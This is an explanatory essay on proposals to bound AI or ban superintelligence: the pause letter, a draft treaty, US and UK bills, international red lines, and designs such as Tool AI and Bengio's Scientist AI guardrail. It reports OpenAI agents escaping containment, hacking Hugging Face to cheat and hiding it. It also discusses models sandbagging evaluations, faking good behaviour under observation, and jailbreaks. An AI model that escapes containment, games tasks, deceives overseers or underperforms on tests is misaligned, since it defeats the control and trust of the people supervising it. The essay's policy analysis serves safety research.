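# Proposals for bounded, verifiably safe AI and for international limits on dangerous AI development

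## What the proposals respond to, and the parts they share

Researchers, campaign groups, legislators and some heads of AI companies have proposed limits on which AI systems anyone may build. Some proposals would allow only *bounded systems*, which developers can show in advance will keep their capabilities and actions within stated limits. Others would use national law or a treaty to forbid or slow particular kinds of AI, above all *superintelligence*, meaning AI that substantially exceeds humans across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Many authors want both. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), argues for preventing the development of superintelligence and building controllable "Tool AI" instead.

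### How developers make a model

Almost all prominent AI systems today use neural networks, mathematical structures made up of billions or trillions of numbers called *weights*. During *training*, developers define a score for how well the network does some task, and an automatic procedure repeatedly finds and makes the small changes to the weights that would improve the score most. Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, then reward it for answers that people prefer and for solutions that work. The finished set of weights is the *model*, and running it to get an answer is *inference*.

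Training and inference both use *compute*, or computing power, which is measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer. Aguirre estimated that training the leading models, as of early 2025, took about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, they would need around a billion years to do that many. Inference takes far less compute per answer, but developers have found that models often do better in mathematics and programming when they use more of it to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. A limit on training compute therefore does not cap how well people can later get the finished model to perform.

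Frontier AI development requires thousands of specialised chips, which only a handful of companies make. Inspectors can count chips and FLOP, which makes both useful for policy. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, base a draft treaty on this fact in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They also concede that FLOP is an imperfect measure, because algorithms and data keep improving, so the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year.

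### Why testing does not settle what a model will do

Scher and colleagues write that a language model's behaviour emerges from training and is not hand-coded by engineers. When a model misbehaves, a programmer therefore can't look for the faulty line, as they could in an ordinary program. Researchers can sometimes identify features of the weights that go with certain inputs, but nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or give it a chosen goal by editing the weights.

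Aguirre compares this with a chess program. Its moves may surprise everyone, but it will only play chess. With a general-purpose model, even the *kinds* of things it can do are not fixed in advance. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, to produce text, but the model had many abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended.

Developers therefore learn what a model does by trying it. One success proves that a model can do something, but repeated failures are much weaker evidence that it can't. Suppose evaluators run 10,000 independent trials and see no dangerous act. They can then be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000, by a standard statistical rule of thumb (divide three by the number of trials). A model that handles a million requests a day could meet that bound and still act dangerously almost 300 times a day.

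Even this bound holds only if the trials resemble real use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 text fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of twenty fragments, and some users deliberately search for ones that get past a developer's safeguards. Scher and colleagues say these prompts, known as jailbreaks, are relatively easy to craft, and take this as a sign that the harder problems of control will not be solved in time. Testing is still worth doing, but it only samples a system's behaviour, so it cannot prove that the behaviour has limits. Aguirre thinks developers could in principle build AI with guaranteed limits, but not with their current methods.

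### AGI, agents, alignment and self-improvement

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as humans across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. Scher and colleagues require human-level performance in all cognitive domains, while Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that matches or beats top experts at essentially everything, which no single human does. He also reads the acronym as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He thinks only humans have all three today, and that combining them in AI creates both the commercial value and the danger.

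An *agent* pursues a goal over many steps by acting on its environment (running programs, sending messages, buying things) with limited human direction. This autonomy distinguishes it from a system that only supplies information. Developers make agents by giving a model tools, such as web search, and adding software that feeds the results of each action back to the model.

*Alignment* is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want. Aguirre divides it into three problems: working out what "we" want, where "we" might be one user or all of humanity; getting the system to act on those wants consistently; and making the system actually have those wants rather than just behave as if it did. The last is the hardest to check, because the system could behave well under observation in either case.

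*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. Aguirre presents it as the extreme form of a feedback loop whose slower forms were already running in 2025. Success with AI attracted investment that paid for better hardware over several years, human researchers with AI assistance built new models over one or two years, and AI systems had begun to generate training data and write some of their own tools. People worry about how fast the extreme form could move. If AI takes over the research, a regulator who needs a year to write a rule may find that the systems it describes are several generations old.

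### What could go wrong, and how likely people think it is

The most familiar danger is misuse, such as the large-scale cyberattacks and new biological weapons that concern Scher and colleagues. They also fear war, because AI that undermines nuclear deterrence could tempt a state to strike first. They fear, too, that AI could allow extreme concentration of power through mass surveillance, propaganda and automated policing. Aguirre worries as much about companies as about governments, because a few firms could take over most economic activity and leave most people without bargaining power.

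Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive all of that. They treat *loss of control* as worse because it may be irreversible. An AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity might cause human extinction deliberately, for instance to stop people from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

An author's proposal depends largely on which danger the author ranks first. Controlling who gets access may be enough if the main danger is misuse, but if it is loss of control, the system must be safe before anyone switches it on, or it must not exist. Aguirre points out that many of the risks remain even if alignment succeeds, and an obedient superintelligence would still give enormous power to whoever gives it orders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), head of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the idea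 of a fixed probability of disaster and argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it.

Experts disagree widely about the odds. Scher and colleagues collect several estimates, all from 2023 to 2025:

- In a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Most respondents, then, gave less than 10%.
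- Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, said 20% in 2023, for an outcome that "turns out catastrophic".
- Amodei has said 10–25%, for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization".
- Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction.

These numbers are estimates of different things. A catastrophe need not mean extinction, and the survey figure is conditional on a technology that may be some way off. They are also judgements, because nobody has a model of AI catastrophe with a track record. There is more agreement that the risk deserves attention. In 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

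Scher and colleagues argue that the exact figure hardly matters, since the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than 10% and would kill far fewer people. The comparison is persuasive, but it does not by itself justify a ban. Someone can accept it and still think that the true risk is much smaller, or that forgoing advanced AI would sacrifice too much progress in medicine and science. Scher and colleagues list lost benefits among the drawbacks of their plan.

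### The pace of progress in 2026

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that relays METR's results, reports that publicly available models in February and March 2026 could complete tasks of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and about 1.5 hours at 80%. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, says the best models in 2023 managed software tasks of a few minutes. The 12-hour figure has an uncertainty range of 5 to 61 hours, and when METR reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. Even if the true figure is much lower, going from minutes to hours in three years is a large change.

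The share of AI research that AI itself performs is harder to measure. In September Anthropic said, using its own measure, that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The best outside evidence so far comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October. The Argentine newspaper Diario Popular summarised the findings in *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with high uncertainty about that share.

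Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The index behind the estimate also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the models' abilities. And METR found that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, which does not quite fit the word "leads". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, broadly agreed with METR. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that METR thinks AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, and that development could by default speed up further. Full recursive self-improvement has not arrived, then, but a partial version appears to be under way inside at least one company.

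### From a pause letter to bills and a draft treaty

Calls for limits took their modern form on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio and Elon Musk, but the laboratories did not pause. Six months later Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom". Later demands went further and were more specific. Aguirre published his plan in March 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence that autumn, and Scher and colleagues had a full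 treaty text ready by November. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom had taken up the idea by September 2026. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). TechRadar reported in *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* that Sanders intends to revive the bill in January 2027. Some company leaders now ask for *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI without stopping it. Amodei's November essay was the second part of such a call, as Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals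 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

### Six questions for any proposal

The proposals differ in length and ambition, but each has to specify what it forbids, what it still allows, who bears the burden of proof, how to check compliance, what happens to violators, and what ends the restriction.

| | Pause letter, 2023 (Future of Life Institute) | Draft treaty, 2025 (Scher and colleagues) | US bill, 2026 (Sanders and Casar) |
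|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP; research that leads towards superintelligence or weakens inspections | Superintelligence; for a time, all advanced AI development |
| Allowed | Other AI development, including safety work on existing systems | Use of existing AI; runs below 10²² FLOP freely, and runs between the thresholds with approval and monitoring | Advanced AI that passes federal review |
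| Burden of proof | On developers: safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" | On those who want to resume | On developers, who need approval before deployment |
| Checking | Independent outside audits | Tracking and monitoring of chips, interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence work | A new federal agency that monitors frontier systems |
| Violators | A government moratorium if laboratories will not pause | Sanctions and, if needed, disruption of the project | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" |
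| End | After at least six months, with shared safety protocols in place | When superintelligence can be safe, perhaps after decades | For the pause, when the agency has working rules; for the ban, never |

Restrictions on AI development can be defined by compute or by capability. Officials can measure compute before a training run starts, but it is only a rough proxy for danger. Capability is more directly related to the danger, but developers often discover what a system can do only after they have built it. What remains allowed largely determines how burdensome the restriction is, and so how many people will support it.

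The burden of proof deserves more attention than it usually gets, because testing has limits. Two laws with identical lists of forbidden systems could have opposite effects on a model that has passed every trial but whose behaviour outside the trials nobody can vouch for. The model could be sold if the regulator has to demonstrate danger, but not if the developer has to demonstrate safety.

Checking compliance and punishing violations work differently between countries than within one. A national agency can demand records and send people to prison. A treaty body has to persuade governments that distrust each other to open their data centres, and it cannot arrest anyone if a great power cheats. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on independent monitoring by the United States and China, backed by sanctions and forcible disruption.

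A ban also needs a condition for ending it. If it is to last "until it is safe", someone has to decide when that is, and by what standard. If the standard is too vague, the ban could last forever or be dropped at the first change of government. If it is too easy to meet, developers will satisfy it formally without making their systems safe. The answers to these design questions also constrain each other. For example, a low compute threshold leaves a wider margin for error, but it covers more universities and small firms, which means more inspections and more opponents.

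## Which systems would be forbidden

Proposals to forbid some AI systems define those systems in four main ways: by their overall capability, by whether they combine certain properties, by whether they can do particular dangerous things, and by whether their developers can justify a claim about their limits. Some of these definitions would not affect any current product, while others would make the leading models illegal today.

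### Overall ability

The simplest approach is to forbid AI that is much better than people at thinking. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Superintelligence Statement, whose signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions hold. Scientists must have reached a "broad" consensus that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public must show "strong" support for going ahead. More than 71,000 people have signed, including the Turing Award winners Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon.

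The demand itself does not define superintelligence, but a preamble describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Under that description, a model that beat every mathematician and programmer but ran a large project less well than an experienced manager would arguably still be legal.

The two conditions are independent. Scientists could agree that superintelligence is safe and the public could still refuse it, perhaps because people don't want to lose their jobs or their say in how society is run. The Statement doesn't specify who would judge whether either condition holds, or set a threshold for "broad" or "strong". The blogger thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the Statement's position and 5% support for the status quo. This polling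 measures support for imposing a prohibition, so it doesn't establish how much support would be enough to lift one.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the American bill from September 2026, draws the same kind of line but would make the ban permanent. Its exact wording matters more because people could go to prison under it, but the published versions differ. The summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, their press release (reprinted by the Orlando Advocate) defined superintelligence as "an AI that exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*,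 describes the bill text in nearly the same terms, as covering a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

Suppose a regulator has a list of 100 cognitive tasks, and a model equals people at 45, beats them at 30 and does worse at 25. The summary's wording would forbid this model because it matches or exceeds human performance at 75 tasks, which is surely a broad range. The later wording would not, since the model exceeds human performance at only 30. In effect, the summary would have banned AGI, while the bill as introduced would allow AI that is about as good as people.

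None of these versions of the Act specifies which humans the regulator should compare the model with. A current model may well beat the average adult at most reading and writing tasks, but it beats the best specialist in each field at far fewer. The Statement's preamble avoids this problem by specifying "all humans".

The Act has an alternative test, which a system meets if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. According to the press release, this includes overthrowing the federal government. A system could meet this test without being superhuman at most things. For example, it might be mediocre at law and literature but superb at designing pathogens and organising their release.

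Finally, Casar highlighted the sponsors' proposed ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the capacity to give people "uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign. Developers would need to know whether it would end a project under a ban or, as a warning sign, might lead to closer inspection.

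### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre would object to a single scale of ability on the grounds that ability alone doesn't make AI hard to control. In *Keep the Future Human*, he sorts systems by the three properties in his reading of AGI: *autonomy* (independence of action), *generality* (breadth of scope and the capacity to adapt to new tasks) and *intelligence* (competence at cognitive tasks). He considers systems with one or two of these properties much easier to manage than systems that are strong in all three.

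Many systems are on the safer side. A program that predicts protein shapes can be far better at it than any biologist, but it does only that, and only when asked. A self-driving car needs considerable competence and acts by itself for hours, but it only drives. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject is general and intelligent, but if it has no tools, a person must decide what to do with each answer.

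Aguirre would put systems that combine all three properties under the strictest approval rules and make their developers liable for harm even without negligence. The three properties thus determine how much a developer has to prove. He would ban outright only systems that exceed a cap on compute.

This scheme has an advantage over a test of overall ability because it permits superhuman AI in medicine or engineering, as long as the system is narrow or stays under human direction. Its weak point is autonomy, which developers can add late and with little effort. The chatbot in the example becomes an agent as soon as someone gives it tools, even though its weights don't change. If the law covers only the model as sold, customers can turn a permitted system into a forbidden one afterwards.

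A legislator could fix this by borrowing from the Act's earlier summary and counting any system that is *easily modified* to have all three properties. But then every capable general-purpose model would count, including the chatbot with no tools, unless its developer could stop people from turning it into an agent. The distinction between two properties and three would then exempt mostly narrow systems.

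### Red lines

Rather than describing a type of system, one can list what no AI system may do. The best-known list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At the meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed that no AI system should:

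- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, which includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
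- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

Most of these are limits on what a system is able to do, but the line on power is a limit on what it actually does. This affects enforcement because evaluators can test for an ability in a laboratory before release, but may learn about an action only after it has happened.

In September 2025 a broader group issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed. They included former heads of state, several Nobel laureates and a few senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though not the companies themselves. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

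The Global Call leaves the choice of red lines to governments and offers only examples. Several concern how people use AI, such as giving it control of nuclear weapons, using lethal autonomous weapons, conducting mass surveillance, and impersonating humans. Others concern the systems themselves, such as self-replication or AI that nobody can shut down after losing control of it. The Global Call is therefore broader than the Beijing list, and it was probably easier to sign because nobody had to commit to particular wording for the red lines.

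Governments have made little progress towards the deadline. Within days of the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. At the General Assembly a year later, Trump again opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reported. That same week, Representative Ro Khanna was still calling for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". An operational global agreement by 31 December 2026 therefore looks very unlikely. This failure of diplomacy doesn't show that governments cannot write or enforce red lines. The European Union already forbids some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring.

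An incident in July 2026 helps show how the lines would work. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for an assignment. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

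That seems to be exactly what the scientists in Beijing wanted to prevent. But whether it crossed their red lines depends on whether the losses were "serious", and on whether agents that tried to hide one operation can "consistently" mislead their designers. The developer could plausibly argue that neither condition was met. A usable red line needs a number, or at least a description of a test, instead of words like "serious" and "consistently".

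### Systems whose limits nobody can justify

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Andrea Miotti and three co-authors to prevent superintelligence for twenty years, would forbid "unbounded" AI. A system is unbounded if nobody can give a sound justification, in advance, for the claim that it lacks specified dangerous capabilities, so the burden of proof is on the developer.

A spam filter that has no tools and can only return one of two labels for each message will never break into a bank. Its developer can explain why in a paragraph, and the explanation holds for every possible message. A developer of a large language model has test results but no comparable explanation.

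*A Narrow Path* combines this ban with others:

- **AI that improves AI.** If systems can upgrade themselves or each other, a justification written for last month's version may no longer apply.
- **AI that can break out of its environment**, for instance by getting into computers that its operators never authorised it to use. Limits that operators impose from outside are worth little if the system can escape them.
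- **Superintelligence itself**, together with limits on how generally capable systems may become on the way there.

Each ban supports the others, because a claim that a system stays within bounds is only as reliable as the assurance that the system will not change or move. The proposal also includes national and international institutions to administer the rules.

Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that has since tried to put a ban into British law. It drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law.

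### How Claude would fare

Claude, Anthropic's leading model in autumn 2026, is a useful test case because outsiders have examined how the company uses it.

| Line | Would it forbid Claude? | What makes the answer unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence Statement | No | Little. Claude does not outperform all humans at essentially everything |
| The Act's ability test, as introduced | Probably not | The bill's sponsors do not specify which humans to compare it with, or how to count domains |
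| The Act's precursor characteristics | Possibly | Any fluent language model can deceive someone, so the answer depends on how much deception counts |
| Aguirre's three properties | Close to the line; it would face strict approval, not automatic prohibition | It is general and capable, but people still direct much of its work |
| Beijing red lines | Not on self-improvement, while people approve and assist; uncertain on weapons, cyberattacks and deception | The lines need test procedures and thresholds for harm |
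| Unbounded AI, in *A Narrow Path* | Yes | Little, unless regulators accept testing as a justification |
| AI that improves AI, in *A Narrow Path* | Probably | Claude contributes to research on new models, but "improves" could mean anything from fixing code to designing the successor |

It is clear that Claude is not superintelligent by the Statement's description and that Anthropic can't show everything that Claude will never do. The other answers are less clear because they depend on facts that are changing quickly. If Anthropic's researchers began to hand over whole projects to Claude, it would move further into Aguirre's most restricted category, even if its weights stayed the same. It would cross the Beijing line on self-improvement only if the researchers also stopped approving and assisting that work.

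### Vague definitions

Critics can reasonably complain that the phrase "most domains" leaves it unclear what is criminal. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and this phrase could fail that test unless someone lists the domains.

It is also unclear what counts as one system. A company could use ordinary software to combine several narrow models, and the combination might outperform humans in most domains even though no single model does. Thousands of copies of one model working together may also achieve things that one copy can't. A definition that covers only individual models would miss both cases.

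Even the meaning of the word "superintelligence" has become less stable. In September 2026 Trump said he had directed his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A statute that relied on the word's ordinary meaning could cover all AI or none.

Supporters can answer this well by keeping the general definition as a statement of purpose and tying it to something officials can measure. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, does this by having the parties assume that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation is aiming for superintelligence. An enforcer would then have to prove only that the project exceeded a limit without permission, and would not have to settle what intelligence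 is.

This presumption removes most of the vagueness, but it treats people who break the limits while working on something harmless as if they were building superintelligence. It also makes the ban depend almost entirely on the numerical limits, so the ban will be a bad one if those limits are a bad proxy. These drawbacks seem acceptable in a treaty, where the parties need to agree quickly on whether someone has cheated. They are more troubling in a law that sends individuals to prison, where a defendant should at least have the chance to rebut the presumption.

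### Existing systems

Many people who would support a ban on superintelligence don't want to lose the AI they already use. Casar, who seems aware of this, told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of possible "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call. The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" also moves the threshold further from current products, whatever the sponsors' reason.

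The precursor provision, by contrast, would cover every popular chatbot if read literally, because any model that can write a persuasive lie has the capacity to deceive humans. The department would have to interpret that phrase much more narrowly, perhaps as deceiving the people testing or supervising the system. The Beijing wording is better on this point because it concerns designers and regulators.

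Another possible reply is to exempt existing systems. Scher and colleagues design their agreement to halt dangerous progress while preserving access to current, safe applications. An exemption would make a ban much less disruptive, and it has a practical basis because people have some experience of how today's systems behave. But it is hard to reconcile with a ban on unbounded AI. If a system is unacceptable because it lacks a justification, it is still unacceptable after two years on the market. Advocates of the stricter approach either have to accept that today's leading models must be withdrawn, or admit that they are tolerating a known risk because withdrawal would be too disruptive. The second position seems defensible to me, but it means that the choice of which systems to forbid is partly political.

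### Finding out too late

The most serious problem with a line based on overall ability is that someone may have to build the forbidden system before anyone can tell it is forbidden. One task the sponsors give the new department is to "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". That assumes officials will discover the system in time and be able to switch it off, even though it may by definition be capable of disempowering humanity.

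Testing during development helps only if the system shows its real abilities. Investigators later caught the OpenAI agents that hid their cheating, but a more capable system could deliberately perform badly in the tests that determine whether it is legal.

The natural solution is to draw the lines earlier. The Act's precursor characteristics are meant to identify dangerous systems before they become superintelligent, and Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement. The annotated draft treaty likewise defines dangerous activities to include precursor steps, not only the final step of creating superintelligence. These additions are sensible, but if evaluators find a precursor by testing a finished model, the capability already exists, so the margin of safety depends on how far the precursor is from the catastrophe. A model that can help design a biological weapon may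 leave no margin, since the harm could follow directly.

Only a ban on unbounded AI would, in principle, avoid the problem of discovery altogether, because an inspector can see that a developer has no adequate justification before the developer runs anything. But this ban would forbid far more than the others, including an unknown number of harmless systems that nobody yet knows how to show are safe. How serious this drawback is depends on how much useful AI people could build under the ban.

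## Designs that would stay useful without acting on their own

People would give up less under a ban on unbounded AI if they could get most of what they want from systems with known limits. Several researchers have proposed such systems. In most of their designs, the AI supplies information or finishes a small task, and a person, or ordinary software that a person can read, decides what action to take.

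### Tool AI

In "Engineering the future", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre proposes an alternative he calls "Tool AI", which covers any system that lacks the full combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He worries least about systems with only one of these properties. An auction-bidding bot acts by itself but only bids, a small language model can discuss anything but not very well, and AlphaGo is superhuman but only plays Go. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and harder to manage. Aguirre doesn't claim that tools are safe, but he compares their danger to that of a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

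Since a narrow tool can't run a whole project, he would combine many such tools with ordinary software in a composite system. Some parts could be opaque neural networks, but none would come close to AGI, and people could monitor how the parts work together. A hospital might connect a model that reads scans, another that searches the medical literature and a conventional program that checks doses, and a doctor would choose the treatment.

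For Aguirre, control requires that people make the important decisions and that developers guarantee limits on what any part of a system that acts on its own can do. A guarantee, in his sense, gives the probability of something happening and a reason to believe that figure, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. He hopes mathematical proof will eventually supply many of these reasons.

The human decision is the easiest part of a composite system to remove. If the hospital replaced the doctor with a rule that accepts the top-ranked treatment, every other component would stay the same, but the system would act on its own.

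Aguirre admits that curing diseases would take longer with tools than with AGI, and considers this a real drawback. He thinks waiting is still better, because almost everyone could enjoy the benefits later if AGI became safe. This is less convincing for long delays, since roughly 60 million people die each year. He also expects misuse to continue. A capable and obedient tool could do the work of a team of chemists for someone who wants a chemical weapon. Users can also strip the safeguards from any model whose weights are public, so he wants strong restrictions on what developers release. Even then, he calls such tools only "probably manageable", and only while they remain comparable to the best systems of early 2025, which the best models of late 2026 far surpass.

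### Narrow services and steps that people can follow

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described a future of "Comprehensive AI Services", in which a growing range of services would each do a bounded job, instead of one system doing everything. A drug company might use one service to propose molecules, another to predict their side effects and a third to criticise the plan for a clinical trial. Each would receive a task with a limit on time and compute, return a result and stop. People would choose between the results, and no single system would need to pursue a goal like "cure this disease" for years.

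Drexler applied the same idea to AI research. Services could find better algorithms, prepare data and test models, so AI could speed up AI development without any system rewriting itself. This addresses the worry about a single self-improving agent, but AI could still advance fast enough to leave regulators several generations behind. *A Narrow Path* would ban AI that improves AI, which would probably rule out using services this way.

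The industry has since moved towards large general models that can translate, program and summarise contracts. A user can still treat such a model as a service by giving it one bounded job at a time. But the limit then depends on the user's restraint, whereas a program that can only translate has the limit built in.

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023), of the London AI company Conjecture, proposed in *Cognitive Emulation* to build systems that reason roughly as people do, so that people can understand why the systems succeed and predict where they will fail. Such a system would break a task into steps that a human could follow and return its answer with a record of those steps. It would rely on opaque models as little as possible. The system should stay bounded because its abilities would remain close to human ones.

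This is stricter than asking a chatbot to show its reasoning, because a chatbot can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. It is also harder to build. If a language model performs each step, nobody fully understands the steps, but if no step uses one, the system may not be very capable. Errors also accumulate over long chains. If each of 100 steps is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain is right only about 37% of the time, unless someone checks the steps along the way. Leahy and Alfour presented the idea as a naive proposal, and it was more a direction for research than a finished design.

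### Scientist AI

Bengio and his collaborators have worked out their design in much more detail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed "Scientist AI", which would predict the world without trying to change it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) added a formal argument for its safety. The system takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true. If a chemist asked whether a molecule would damage the liver and gave "yes" as the possible answer, it might return 12%.

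An ordinary language model learns to continue text as people would, so it may also learn their mistakes, flattery and drive to protect themselves. Scientist AI would instead learn from labelled statements. If a website claims that garlic cures flu, the dataset records only that the website made this claim on a certain date. The dataset can record direct measurements, completed computations and proofs as facts. During training, the system has to explain why the website made the claim. One possible explanation is that garlic cures flu, and another is that the owner sells garlic pills. The 2026 paper specifies what this labelling must achieve but does not give a complete method for doing it.

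The system then weighs the explanations. In the 2025 design, a *world model* proposes theories of cause and effect. Simpler theories start with more weight, and each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight. That weight is then multiplied by the probability the theory gave to the data. An *inference machine* answers questions by taking a weighted average of all the theories' predictions. Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the average.

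In the 2026 version, this network, called the Predictor, can answer directly or first work through intermediate claims that a second component, the Explainer, proposes. The Predictor gives each claim a probability, and a user can inspect the claims afterwards.

The system's answers should be *calibrated*, meaning that about one in ten of the events it gives a 10% probability happen. Most training methods don't ensure this, because a network that puts all its confidence in one of two equally good explanations can score as well as one that splits its confidence between them. Bengio and colleagues also expect more compute to make Scientist AI safer, because each question has a single correct probability, meaning the best estimate from the data, and more training brings the network closer to it. If the data contain no trace of a danger, extra compute won't reveal it.

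### How the guardrail would work

Averaging matters most when Scientist AI checks another system's actions. Suppose an AI agent at a water company proposes raising the pressure in a pipe because a sensor shows a low reading. Two theories could explain the reading.

| | The sensor is faulty | The pipe is leaking |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the theory | 10 bits | 12 bits |
| Relative starting weight | 4 | 1 |
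| Probability of these readings if the theory is true | 2% | 4% |
| Weight after seeing the readings | 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 | 1 × 0.04 = 0.04 |
| Share of the total weight | two thirds | one third |
| Chance that more pressure floods the street | 0.1% | 30% |

The average chance of a flood is ⅔ × 0.1% + ⅓ × 30%, or about 10%. If the company has set a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the action. A system that used only the more likely explanation would have reported 0.1% and let the agent go ahead.

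The same averaging helps when instructions are ambiguous. People have to put the harm they want to prevent into words, which may have several plausible readings. The guardrail can reject an action that is dangerous under only some of them. It can also allow for limited compute by using a stricter limit when its estimate is uncertain.

The 2026 version compares the risk of acting with the risk of not acting. Suppose the street has a 2% chance of flooding even if the agent does nothing. Raising the pressure changes the odds of a flood from 1 to 49 to about 1 to 9, or about 5.5 times as high. Bengio and colleagues measure this increase as the natural logarithm of that ratio, which is the rise in *log-odds* and here is about 1.7. The designer chooses the largest rise to allow. A limit of 0.5, for example, would block any action that raises the odds by more than about 65%, including this one.

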